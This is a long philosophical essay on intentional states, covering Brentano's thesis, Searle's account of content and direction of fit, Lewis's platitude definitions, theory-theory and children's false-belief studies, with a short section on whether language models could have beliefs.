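# Intentional content: whether it can be attributed without a theory of mind, and whether machines could have it

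## What is an intentional state, and what does it mean to attribute one?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything (examples from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality*, 1987). An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, such as a belief, a desire, a fear or a perception. People often attribute such states to one another, as in "she thinks the shop is shut" or "he wants the window open". Philosophers and psychologists disagree over what this practice rests on. Some hold that nobody could say what another person believes without a theory, perhaps an unspoken one, of what beliefs are and how they work. Others think that experience of particular cases could be enough. Another dispute, livelier since computers began to hold conversations, is whether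 a machine could have intentional states at all.

### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who wanted a criterion to separate the subject matter of psychology from that of physics. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he proposed that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love or desire, they love or desire something. He thought no physical phenomenon has an object in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* separates three claims here: that mental states point towards things other than themselves, that these objects have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. The third claim is usually called Brentano's thesis.

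Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues from the 1874 text that by "inexistence" Brentano meant existence *in* the mental act, though many readers have taken the word to mean nonexistence. Brentano held at the time that science can study only appearances, and that appearances exist only in the mind, so he treated Paris and Pegasus alike as objects of thought. He had changed his view by 1911, when he wrote in an appendix that a thinker must exist but the object of the thinking need not, and wondered whether thinking of something was a relation or only "quasi-relational". Later philosophers inherited the puzzle in that form. To use Dennett and Haugeland's example, a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. The object of the desire is not the *idea* of a two-ton diamond, since the person already has that.

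The word "intentional" can also mislead because, in everyday English, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. The philosophers' term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something and has no special connection to purpose. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) describes intentions as examples of intentionality "and nothing more". An intention to finish an article by Friday is an intentional state, but so is the belief that Friday is a holiday.

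One objection to Brentano's thesis is that pains and itches look like mental states that are not about anything. Speaks replies that people feel a pain as located somewhere, so it may well be about that part of the body. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the American philosopher John Searle instead holds that a pain represents nothing beyond itself. The other half of the thesis faces a more obvious objection, because words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental states. The usual defence is that their aboutness comes from people. Searle illustrates the terms this defence needs with examples about thirst. Original intentionality (Searle says "intrinsic") is aboutness that a state has by itself, as when a person who has drunk nothing all day wants water. Derived intentionality is aboutness that users or interpreters give to a thing, as French speakers do to the sentence "j'ai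 grand soif", which might have meant something else or nothing. As-if intentionality is only a manner of speaking, as when a gardener calls a dry lawn thirsty, and Searle does not count it as a kind of intentionality.

A defender of Brentano can use these terms to make the weaker claim that only mental states have *original* intentionality. Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between original and derived intentionality is real. Dennett, for example, rejects any sharp division.

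### Mode, content and proposition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay away. The prediction is based on two of Jay's states, a belief that Sally will be at the party and a desire that he not run into her. Belief and desire are the modes of these states, and the that-clauses give their contents.

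Mode and content vary independently. Jay believes that Sally will be at the party, her brother may hope that she will be, and an old enemy may fear it, all with the same content. That content is a proposition, which is something true or false that a whole sentence can express. States with propositions as their content are called propositional attitudes. Two people can believe the same proposition without sharing a language, as Galileo and an English speaker today both believe that the earth moves. Philosophers have disagreed for over a century about what propositions are. Gottlob Frege placed them in a realm of their own, neither mental nor physical. Bertrand Russell once agreed with him, but by 1918 was dismissing them as "curious shadowy things". Some intentional states do not seem to have propositional content, such as Cleopatra's love for Caesar, since it is hard to find a that-clause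 for what she loved.

The difference in mode matters because belief and desire relate to the world in opposite ways. If Sally has gone to the cinema instead, Jay's belief is false and he ought to change it. If she turns up at his door, his desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and he would like the world to change to match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Searle builds on it with his notion of conditions of satisfaction, meaning whatever must be the case for a state to succeed.

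In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) applies the same distinctions to machines. He points out that it matters greatly whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. An engineer who wants to know what the system is doing needs to know both the mode and the whole proposition. Knowing which concepts are active inside it is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" occur in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans".

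Two contents can also differ even when they are about the same thing. People once called Venus the Morning Star when it appeared before sunrise and the Evening Star when it appeared after sunset, without knowing that these were one planet. Suppose that Ava (an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) sees Venus shining before sunrise and thinks of it as the Morning Star. She has heard of the Evening Star, but thinks it is a different body, one she has never seen, and has no opinion about how bright it is. Then "Ava believes that the Morning Star is bright" is true and "Ava believes that the Evening Star is bright" is false, even though the sentences differ only in which name they use for Venus.

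Ordinary relations are different. If a man is sitting next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then the man is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone thinks. But he can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping, in any ordinary sense, that the Mad Strangler will. Dennett and Haugeland, who give this example, allow that he does hope so in one sense, but argue that there is clearly another in which he does not. Frege's explanation was that a name has a sense, a way of presenting the thing it names, and that the content of a belief is made up of senses rather than the things themselves. Other philosophers hold that a name contributes only the thing it names, so they have to explain Ava's case differently.

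Logicians call a place in a sentence *intensional*, with an s, if replacing a term there with another that applies to the same things can turn truth into falsehood. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm proposed this feature, along with some related ones, as a test for intentionality. It is a poor test in both directions. "The blue line on this map represents the St. Joseph River" reports a case of aboutness but, as Speaks notes, seems to contain no intensional place. Sentences that have nothing to do with minds can also contain intensional places. "Mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they are creatures with hearts" is true, but it becomes false if "kidneys" replaces "hearts", even though the same creatures have both.

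Failure of substitution makes beliefs harder to attribute correctly. An observer who watches Ava point at Venus before dawn knows which object her belief is about but could still report the belief wrongly. A complete list of the objects a subject responds to would not prevent this mistake, because it would omit how the subject thinks of them.

### Attributing a state and having one

To attribute a belief to a subject is to say that the subject has it. An attribution can be false, as when a friend tells people that Jay thinks Sally is coming but Jay has heard nothing about it. Jay surely also has beliefs that nobody, himself included, has ever put into words. How an observer can tell that a subject has a belief is therefore a different question from what makes it the case that the subject has it. It may be possible to answer the first without answering the second, just as a chemist can identify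 acids with litmus paper without knowing what makes a substance an acid.

The philosopher David Lewis drew the distinction in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) with an invented man, Karl. Lewis asks the reader to imagine knowing everything about Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of each particle, his whole physical history, and which events in him depend on which others. From this the reader has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis uses this all-knowing interpreter to dramatize the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and says outright that he is not asking how anyone could detect Karl's beliefs. He therefore sets aside real observers' difficulties, such as missing data and poor memories, as irrelevant. He does assume that the physical facts settle whatever there is to settle, so two physically identical Karls could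 not differ in what they believe.

Speaks separates the question of what makes an inner state a *belief* (its mode) from the question of what gives it the content *that grass is green*. An answer to either could leave the other open.

Some philosophers think that telling whether something has a belief is more closely connected to its having one than the litmus example suggests. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be a subject whose behaviour makes sense, or becomes predictable, once someone attributes them. On the "pure" version that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it. A "supplemented" version adds background conditions, partly to avoid the result that thermometers have beliefs. Interpretationists still need to distinguish attributing a state from having it, because the states a subject has depend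 on the interpretation its behaviour supports, and a careless observer can miss that interpretation.

### What "a prior theory" can mean

Whether attributing a belief requires a theory depends on what kind of theory is meant, and people who argue about this often mean different kinds.

A psychologist who speaks of a "theory of mind" will probably mean a body of general principles in the attributor's head. Someone who predicts that Jay will skip the party seems to rely on the principles that people tend to believe what they have just heard from someone they trust, and that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) calls the view that everyday understanding of other people consists in applying such principles "theory-theory". On the standard account, mindreading (the ability to attribute mental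 states) requires at least a grasp of the modes, the contents, and how the states relate to one another. The attributor need not be able to state any of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, a proposal of this kind may concern a tacit theory as well as an explicit one, much as many linguists credit speakers with a grammar that they could not write down. Whether people do have such principles in their heads is an empirical question.

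A theory of content, by contrast, explains what gives an inner state its content, and therefore which attributions are correct. Speaks presents it as a way to complete the sentence "an internal representation x has the content p if and only if", and lists some of the many proposed completions. One is that p's being the case would cause x under ideal conditions. Another is that x has the biological function of being present when p is the case. People attributed beliefs for thousands of years without any such theory, so attributing them can hardly require one. A theory matters more when two observers disagree about an unfamiliar subject and want to know what would make one of them right.

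Lewis merges the two kinds of theory. He thinks that the principles ordinary people use, which he calls "a mass of platitudes of common sense", also define belief and desire, so a system of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to those principles. Someone could accept that people use the platitudes but deny that the platitudes settle what anyone believes.

An attribution may also depend on a theory held by someone other than the attributor. A learner, whether a child or a computer program, might be given no principles, only thousands of short scenes that other people have labelled with sentences such as "he believes that she is at the party". *Discipline and Label* (2024), a study of the people who annotate data for machine learning, describes the "ground truth" in such data as a construct of human consensus, and notes that disagreements between annotators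 may reflect social and cultural differences. For example, one annotator might label a dog waiting at the door as believing that its owner is on the way home, while another, who thinks that dogs have no beliefs, leaves the label off. The learner then picks up one of these views, or a blend of them, without ever seeing either stated.

Some writers go further and hold that no learning from data is free of theory. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports Andrews's argument for this view, which draws on the No Free Lunch theorems, mathematical results showing that no method of inference is good for every possible subject matter. A method does well in one domain because its built-in assumptions happen to suit that domain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the point to researchers who study the insides of neural networks, whose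 own theories enter at every stage, from choosing a problem to naming what they find. The argument is sound, but it establishes only that a learner needs some assumptions. These need not include a theory of belief, since a preference for simple patterns over complicated ones is also an assumption.

So whether attributing a belief requires a theory may well depend on the kind of theory. One could consistently hold that a child learns to say what others believe without using general principles, that she still picks up her parents' view of what a belief is along with their examples, and that showing whether her attributions or theirs are ever correct would require a theory of content.

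### Language models

The machines in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, an enormous formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Training starts with random weights. A program runs the model over a vast quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the words that came next. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample answers and on scores for its own attempts, until it answers questions and carries out tasks. When the model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These differ from one input to the next, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Chalmers suggests that if a network has attitudes to propositions, the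 active ones would be in the activations, and the standing ones, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

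## What is Searle's account of intentional states?

Searle set out his account in *Intentionality* (1983). In two earlier books he had studied speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as stating, ordering and promising, and he thought that mental states have much the same structure.

### From speech acts to mental states

Searle divides a mental state into two parts, as he does a speech act. If Ruth tells a visitor, "Tom will shut the door", and then orders Tom to shut it, her statement and her order share a content, that Tom will shut the door, but differ in what Searle calls force. He writes a speech act as F(p), where F is the force and p the proposition, and a mental state as S(r), where S is the mode and r the "representative content". Believing that the door is shut is Bel(the door is shut), and wanting it shut is Des(the door is shut). The content r can be less than a whole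 proposition, as in Hate(Harry), an example from the course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*.

Speech acts also express mental states. Someone who states that the door is shut expresses a belief, someone who orders Tom to shut it expresses a desire, and someone who promises to shut it expresses an intention. Baumgartner and Klawitter, in *Intentionality of perception*, stress that Searle explains the mind through language only because readers find language easier to follow. He thinks language depends on the mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998), the conditions of satisfaction of speech acts derive from those of the corresponding psychological states.

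Jafarov (2019) shows in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of Searle's philosophy, that Searle uses "representation" as an abbreviation. When Searle calls a belief a representation, he means only that it has a content and a mode, that its content determines its conditions of satisfaction, and that its mode determines its direction of fit. He rejects the idea that a belief is a picture in the head or an inner sentence that somebody has to read.

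### Direction of fit

The idea of direction of fit comes from a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective has written "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the record, and he can correct it by changing the word.

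For Searle, beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, like the detective's record, while desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, like the shopper's list. According to the course notes, a quick test for mind-to-world fit is whether it makes sense to call the state true or false.

Some states fail the test without being like desires either. If Ruth regrets having left the door open, her regret is neither true nor false, and she is not waiting for the world to come into line with it. Gladness is similar. Searle gives such states a "null" direction of fit, because they take it for granted that something has happened. But he thinks that they contain states with an ordinary direction of fit, and for being sorry he writes:

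Sorry(p) → Bel(p) & Des(not-p)

If Ruth regrets leaving the door open, she believes that she left it open and wishes that she had not. But she could have that belief and that wish without regretting it.

Searle hoped that every intentional state would turn out to contain a belief or a desire, so that his account would cover them all. Jafarov doubts this. A person can imagine something without believing it or wanting it. The philosopher David Velleman pointed to assumptions made only for the sake of argument, as when a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number to refute the idea. Nothing has gone wrong if such an assumption fails to match the facts. These counterexamples seem right, and they limit the account to beliefs, desires, intentions and the states built out of them. Those are also the states people most often attribute when they explain what someone did.

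### Conditions of satisfaction

Searle calls a belief satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an intention if the person carries it out. He needed a word for success that would cover all three, because desires and intentions cannot be true.

Searle uses "conditions of satisfaction" to mean both a requirement and the thing required. For Ruth's belief that the door is shut, the requirement is that the door be shut, and the thing required is the door's actually being shut. A false belief has conditions of satisfaction only in the first sense, because nothing in the world meets the requirement. Searle calls the ambiguity "quite harmless, indeed useful". Jafarov thinks it does some harm, because "content determines the conditions of satisfaction" is nearly trivial in the first sense but a bold claim in the second. In the second sense, it would mean that what is in a person's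 head is enough to determine which things in the world the person is thinking about, which many philosophers deny.

The first sense gives Searle an answer to Brentano's puzzle about objects that do not exist. *A Neo-Searlean Theory of Intentionality* (Georgalis, 2022) gives the example of the explorer Ponce de León, who wanted to find the Fountain of Youth. The fountain did not exist, so his desire had no object, and Searle sees no need to invent one. The desire still had a content, which specified what would have counted as finding the fountain. Tim Crane objects that if a state can lack an object, it becomes hard to say what makes it intentional at all. Georgalis replies that its content makes it intentional, whether or not it has an object. Thoughts about Zeus and thoughts about Pegasus differ because different things would satisfy them, although nothing does. This seems a good answer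 to Crane, provided one can say what it is for a state to have a content.

The table lists three of Ruth's states, all about the door being shut. The last column covers the case where a draught then blows it shut.

| State | Direction of fit | Conditions of satisfaction | After the draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the door is shut | Mind-to-world | The door is shut | True |
| Desire that the door be shut | World-to-mind | The door is shut, however that comes about | Fulfilled |
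| Intention to shut the door | World-to-mind | Ruth shuts the door, and this intention causes her to do so | Not carried out |

### Why an intention must cause the action

The draught gives Ruth what she wanted but does not carry out her intention. Kissine (2007) makes the same point in *Direction of Fit*. An intention to lift one's arm remains unfulfilled if somebody else hoists the arm with a rope and pulley. Searle concludes that an intention includes a further requirement, that it cause the intended action. He calls such states causally self-referential. Orders are similar. If Tom was about to shut the door anyway and did not hear Ruth, he did what she ordered but did not obey her.

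Adding "and the intention causes it" is not enough. Suppose Ruth intends to slam the door on an unwelcome caller, and the thought makes her so nervous that her knees give way. She falls against the door and it slams. Her intention caused the slam through a movement of her own body, but she did not slam the door intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

Searle deals with such cases by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A prior intention is formed before the action, like Ruth's plan to slam the door. An intention in action belongs to the action itself, and the nearest ordinary word for it is "trying". The course notes write the two out for the raising of an arm:

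- Prior intention: (I raise my arm, and this prior intention causes me to raise it)
- Intention in action: (my arm goes up, and this intention in action causes it to go up)

A prior intention is satisfied only by an action, and an intention in action by a bodily movement, since an action, for Searle, consists of an intention in action together with the movement it causes. When Ruth fell, she had a plan and her body moved, but she was not trying to do anything, so there was no action and her prior intention went unfulfilled. The distinction also covers things people do on the spur of the moment, since, as McDowell (2011) notes, a person can act intentionally without having had a prior intention to do so. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, credits Searle's distinction with helping to solve several difficulties.

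It does not rule out every deviant case, because one can also arise between the trying and the movement. Suppose that Ruth tries to push the door, her arm is numb, and a friend who sees her straining pulls a cord that swings the arm forward. Her trying has caused the movement, as the second formula requires, but it is doubtful that she pushed the door. Kissine follows the philosopher Joëlle Proust in treating intentions in action as brain processes that start a movement, compare its effects with expectations based on past experience, and adjust it as it continues. That would presumably exclude Ruth's case, since her friend is the one adjusting the movement. But the account then requires a particular kind of causation, which the phrase "this intention causes it" does not specify.

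The content of an intention matters in the same way as the content of Ava's belief about the Morning Star. Oedipus intended to kill the stranger who had provoked him. The stranger was his father, but Oedipus did not intend to kill his father. Searle accepts that Oedipus killed his father but denies that he did so intentionally.

### Perception

Searle finds the same self-reference in perception. He borrows an argument from Paul Grice, which can be told with doors. Ruth is looking at a shut door at the end of a corridor when someone slides a mirror in front of her, so that she now sees the reflection of a different door that looks just the same. Her experience has not changed, and there is still a shut door where she takes one to be. But she no longer sees that door, because it is no longer causing her experience. Searle therefore writes the content of the original experience as:

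Vis. Exp. (the door is shut, and the fact that the door is shut causes this Vis. Exp.)

In Searle's account, perception and action are mirror images. When Ruth sees the door, her experience has to fit the door, and the door causes the experience. When she shuts it, the door has to fit her intention, and the intention causes the change in the door. Memory is like perception, since remembering an event requires a memory that the event itself caused. Belief is different, because a lucky guess about the door can be true even if the door didn't influence it.

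One may doubt that this causal condition belongs in the *content* of an experience, since nobody who looks at a door seems to notice, as part of the view, that the door is causing the experience. Searle answers that the content does not contain a description of itself, and that he finds the condition by asking what would have to be the case for the experience to succeed, not by introspection. Jafarov's objection is better. A person can believe, want or imagine that the door is shut, so the same content can occur in different modes. But the causal requirement applies whenever someone sees something, whatever they see, and does not apply when they want something instead. This suggests that the requirement belongs to the mode. The argument is convincing, but even if the requirement belongs there, to say that Ruth sees the door is still to make a claim about what caused her experience.

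### Kissine's objection to direction of fit

Searle explained direction of fit by saying which side has the "responsibility" for a mismatch, but Kissine objects that this is only a metaphor. Suppose Ruth believes it will rain tomorrow, a farmer wants it to rain tomorrow, and the day stays dry. Neither the belief nor the desire matches the world. One can say that Ruth's belief is at fault and the farmer's desire is not, but Kissine asks what that means. He accepts that Ruth will drop her belief, while the farmer cannot fix the mismatch by calling his desire mistaken. In his view, this describes how rational people behave once they discover the mismatch, but does not explain how the two states differed in the first place.

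Kissine's replacement account is based on causation. On this account, a belief based on perception has two conditions. If an observer sees a man walking out of a fog and believes that he is wearing a red cap, the man must fit the description under which the observer thinks of him, and the observer's perceptual contact with the man must have caused the belief. An intention also has two conditions, but the causation runs in the opposite direction. What happens must fit the description under which the person intended it, and a chain of intentions in action must have brought it about. A desire only requires that what happens fit the description, however it comes about.

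This works well for beliefs about things a person has encountered. It works less well for a belief such as that the president of France, whoever that may be, likes oysters, because the believer may have had no contact with the president. Kissine says that the description itself then relates the believer to the president. But someone could *want* the president of France to like oysters, under the same description, and he holds that a desire involves no such relation. He points out that a person who learns that the president dislikes oysters has to give up the belief but can keep the desire. That is very close to the fact about rational people that he had found insufficient in Searle. Perhaps nothing more basic is available for beliefs of this general kind. If so, direction of fit would partly consist in what people do when they discover a mismatch, which an observer can at least look for.

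### The Network and the Background

Searle holds that an intentional state has its conditions of satisfaction only in relation to many other intentional states, which he calls the Network. For example, to want to run for President of the United States, Jimmy Carter needed beliefs such as that the United States is a republic and that it holds periodic elections, and desires such as that people vote for him. Searle then imagines a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer whose brain is in exactly the state that realized Carter's desire, and who finds himself uttering the sounds "I want to run for the Presidency of the United States". This man does not want to be President, because he has none of the surrounding beliefs and desires.

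Searle thought it would be impossible to list the whole Network behind one desire. There would be far too many states, most of them unconscious, and the list would soon contain items that hardly seem to be beliefs at all, such as that elections take place on the surface of the earth and that this surface is solid. Searle would have been surprised if his desk had not resisted his touch, but he did not think that he went about *believing* that it would. He knew how to write on the desk and stack books on it, and he took its hardness for granted in doing so. Such abilities and habits, which do not represent anything, make up what he calls the Background. He holds that intentional states have the conditions of satisfaction they do only against this Background.

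Searle gives several arguments for the Background. One concerns the word "open", which he takes to have the same literal meaning in "Tom opened the door" and "The surgeon opened the wound", though anyone who tried to open a wound the way one opens a door would have misunderstood. Searle thinks people understand the two sentences differently because they are familiar with the practices involved, and that they don't know what to make of "Bill opened the sun" because they have no practice of opening suns. Jafarov, drawing on the philosopher Emma Borg, replies that a competent speaker does understand such sentences, however odd a world would have to be to make them true. That reply seems right, and it weakens this argument.

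The argument from rules is stronger. A beginner at skiing follows instructions, such as to lean forward. Many cognitive scientists have supposed that an expert still follows them, only unconsciously and very fast. Searle thinks that with practice the rules become "progressively irrelevant" and the body responds to the slope. A regress argument supports this view. A person has to apply a rule's content to the case at hand. If that always took a further rule, the person would have to apply that rule too, and so on without end. Since people do manage to ski, they must at some point rely on an ability to apply a rule without consulting another one. The same holds for beliefs and desires, which a person also has to apply to particular situations.

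Jafarov accepts the regress argument as a reason to believe in such abilities, but adds that it does not show that they help fix any conditions of satisfaction. Nor does it rule out the corresponding beliefs, since Carter could have both believed that the ground is solid and known how to walk on it. Searle came to place the Background entirely in the brain, but Jafarov objects that skiing and even speaking also require the rest of the body. Searle made the Network part of the Background in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* because he held that an unconscious belief is only a capacity of the brain to produce conscious thoughts. This view ties his account of content closely to consciousness.

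The Network and the Background seem to have different consequences for the attribution of mental states. If Searle is right about the Network, nobody can correctly attribute a single belief or desire to a subject that has no others. An observer who says that Carter wants to be President is committed to many claims about what else Carter believes, even if the observer could not list them. This fits well with the view that people understand one another by using a theory, since a theory is one way to keep track of the connections among mental states.

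The Background gives a reason to doubt that people understand others by means of a theory. Suppose that people rely on principles, such as that others tend to do what they think will get them what they want. An observer who wants to predict whether Jay will go to the party still has to see that this principle applies, that Jay's remark about Sally was not a joke, and that avoiding her matters more to him than the free food. Further principles might help with each of these judgements, but by the regress argument they cannot go on forever. Much of people's understanding of others could therefore be a skill they learn by dealing with them, as a skier develops a feel for snow.

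The argument shows that the chain of rules must end in an ability, but it does not settle how many principles lie above that ability. A defender of unconscious principles could also say that a brain may apply a principle without consulting anything, much as a pocket calculator carries out its steps without reading a manual. Searle would presumably reply that such a brain has a mechanism and does not follow a rule. The two sides would then agree that the chain of rules ends, but disagree over whether what ends it should be called a theory.

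### Is the account circular?

A critic can object that Searle's account is circular. Searle says that Ruth's belief is about the door because it has a content, and that this content determines the conditions under which the belief is true. A pebble on the path has no such conditions. If the critic asks why a state of Ruth's brain should have them, the account offers only terms such as "representation", "fit" and "satisfaction", which already involve aboutness.

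Searle accepts the description but does not think it counts against him. He holds that intentional states cannot be defined in terms free of intentionality, so he did not try to define them that way. Baumgartner and Klawitter quote him as saying that there are mental phenomena "which cannot be reduced to something else". He compares his method with Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases like "the King of France", in which Russell worked out the conditions under which sentences containing them would be true. Searle does the same for beliefs, desires and other intentional states. He treats how the brain produces these states as a separate, biological question. He holds that processes among neurons cause intentionality, although it remains irreducible.

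This is a fair reply. A grammar can describe how verbs take objects without explaining what makes a noise a word, and nobody calls it circular for that reason. But it would not much help someone who had recorded strange noises in a forest and wondered whether they were speech. Searle's account has the same limitation. If a subject has beliefs and desires, the account describes how they differ, what would satisfy each of them, and which of them must have particular causes. An observer who is unsure whether the subject has any, or who disagrees with someone else about their content, needs a theory of content, which Searle does not offer.

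## Do people use a theory when they say what others believe?

Most people who say that Jay thinks Sally is coming to the party would probably be surprised to hear that they had applied a theory. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) ask why so many philosophers and cognitive scientists believe that people use a theory in this way, when almost nobody else believes it. They trace the idea to a story by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and to the way cognitive scientists explain skills in general.

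### Jones and his theory of thoughts

In 1956, Sellars imagined a prehistoric community whose language has words for things that everyone can observe, including what people do and say, but no words for thoughts. A genius called Jones notices that his neighbours act intelligently both when they reason aloud and when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech", which nobody can hear. Jones posits thoughts much as a physicist posits molecules to explain how gases behave. He teaches the theory to his neighbours, who use it to explain one another's behaviour.

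Later they learn to apply the theory to themselves. At first Dick has to watch his own behaviour to work out what he is thinking, just as Tom has to watch Dick's. Jones then trains Dick to do without this evidence. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and Dick's behaviour supports the claim, and frowns when the behaviour does not. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts directly and fairly reliably. His training consists entirely of corrected examples, but Jones relies on the theory to decide which reports to applaud.

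Sellars claimed only that this could have happened, not that it had. If it had, people would talk about their minds just as they do now, but their talk would be theoretical, and even a sincere report of one's own thoughts could be wrong. One difficulty is that real parents do not teach their children a theory of mind and could not state one if asked. Stich and Ravenscroft answer that the theory may be tacit, like the rules of grammar that cognitive scientists use to explain how people speak.

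### Defining belief by platitudes

Lewis, who thought that common-sense platitudes define "belief" and "desire", worked out how such a definition could go. A platitude, in his sense, is a generalisation that almost everyone accepts and knows that others accept. One of Stich and Ravenscroft's examples is that a person who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. A toy theory of three platitudes is enough to show the method:

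1. When rain falls in front of a person's open eyes, she comes to believe that it is raining.
2. When a person puts on her best coat, she comes to want to stay dry.
3. A person who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella when she goes out.

The next step is to replace "believe that it is raining" with "be in state X" and "want to stay dry" with "be in state Y":

1. When rain falls in front of a person's open eyes, she comes to be in state X.
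2. When a person puts on her best coat, she comes to be in state Y.
3. A person who is in states X and Y takes an umbrella when she goes out.

If T(X, Y) stands for these three lines together, the definition is:

The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry = the pair of states X and Y such that T(X, Y)

Belief and desire might be two brain states that nobody has yet identified. Lewis defines each partly in terms of the other, but he avoids the charge of circularity that Searle faces, because apart from X and Y, T(X, Y) contains only terms for weather, clothes and behaviour.

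The toy theory is far too small. It fails for a woman who thinks her umbrella is broken, or who would rather get wet than look silly, and each correction brings in further beliefs and desires. A realistic version would need many platitudes, most of them qualified by "typically". If no states came close to fitting them, there would be no beliefs or desires. Eliminativist philosophers expect this outcome and compare beliefs to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

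### The false-belief task

Lewis's proposal is about what mental words mean. Theory-theorists further claim that people have the platitudes, or deeper principles behind them, in their heads. Much of the evidence for or against this comes from children.

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came back. A child who considers only where the chocolate is will say "in the drawer". To answer "in the cupboard", a child has to take into account that Maxi has a belief she knows is false.

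*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies of such tasks. At two and a half, children got more than 80% of the answers wrong. They reached 50% correct at three years and eight months, and about 75% a year later. Until about three years and five months, they did significantly worse than chance, so they were not simply confused. It made no difference whether Maxi was a doll or a real person, or whether the question was where he would look or what he would think. Presenting the move as a trick on Maxi helped children of all ages about equally. The ages vary between countries. In *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind* (2018), a Japanese study, only 7 of 28 four-year-olds passed, compared with 19 of 27 six-year-olds.

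Children make the same mistake about themselves. In one version, a child sees a crayon box, says that it contains crayons, and opens it to find sweets. Young three-year-olds often say "sweets" when asked what they thought was in the box before they opened it. Wellman and colleagues found that children were as bad at reporting their own earlier beliefs as at judging other people's. This fits Sellars's story, in which people use one theory for themselves and for others. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the child no longer has the earlier belief and so could not observe it even with perfect access to her own mind.

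Wellman and colleagues conclude that children's concept of the mind really changes in these years. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares the change to a scientist giving up a theory as counterevidence builds up, while nativists think much of children's theory of mind is innate. In *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) object that the pooled results don't help identify the mechanism at work. They have a point, because children clearly get better at something, but they could be acquiring principles about belief or merely learning to set aside what they know themselves.

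Passing a false-belief task may not require an understanding of belief. In *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* (2022), 50 children passed both false-belief trials, but 27 of them failed at least one of two trials in which the character's belief was true. Perhaps the true-belief questions confused them because the answers were so obvious. Or perhaps some of them used a simpler rule, such as that people who have been away get things wrong.

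### Infants

Some psychologists think that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an adult who put a toy in one of two boxes and did not see it move to the other. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy was, as though they had expected her to try the other one. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person with a false belief would reach.

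Even if these results were solid, they would not show that infants attribute beliefs. An infant could rely on the rule that people go to where they last saw something. This rule is a general principle, but it does not mention belief. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews several such simpler explanations, including this one.

The results also have not replicated reliably. Kulke (2018) repeated four of the best-known tasks that measure where children look in anticipation of someone's action, using the original materials. Only one reproduced the original result, and it no longer did so once the researchers removed confounds. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 children aged 25 months and found no sign that they used beliefs to anticipate actions. Many did not anticipate the person's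 action even in the warm-up, so the task may have been a poor test. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce the 2005 finding. They suggest that toddlers may track whether someone knows where an object is, but not what that person believes about it.

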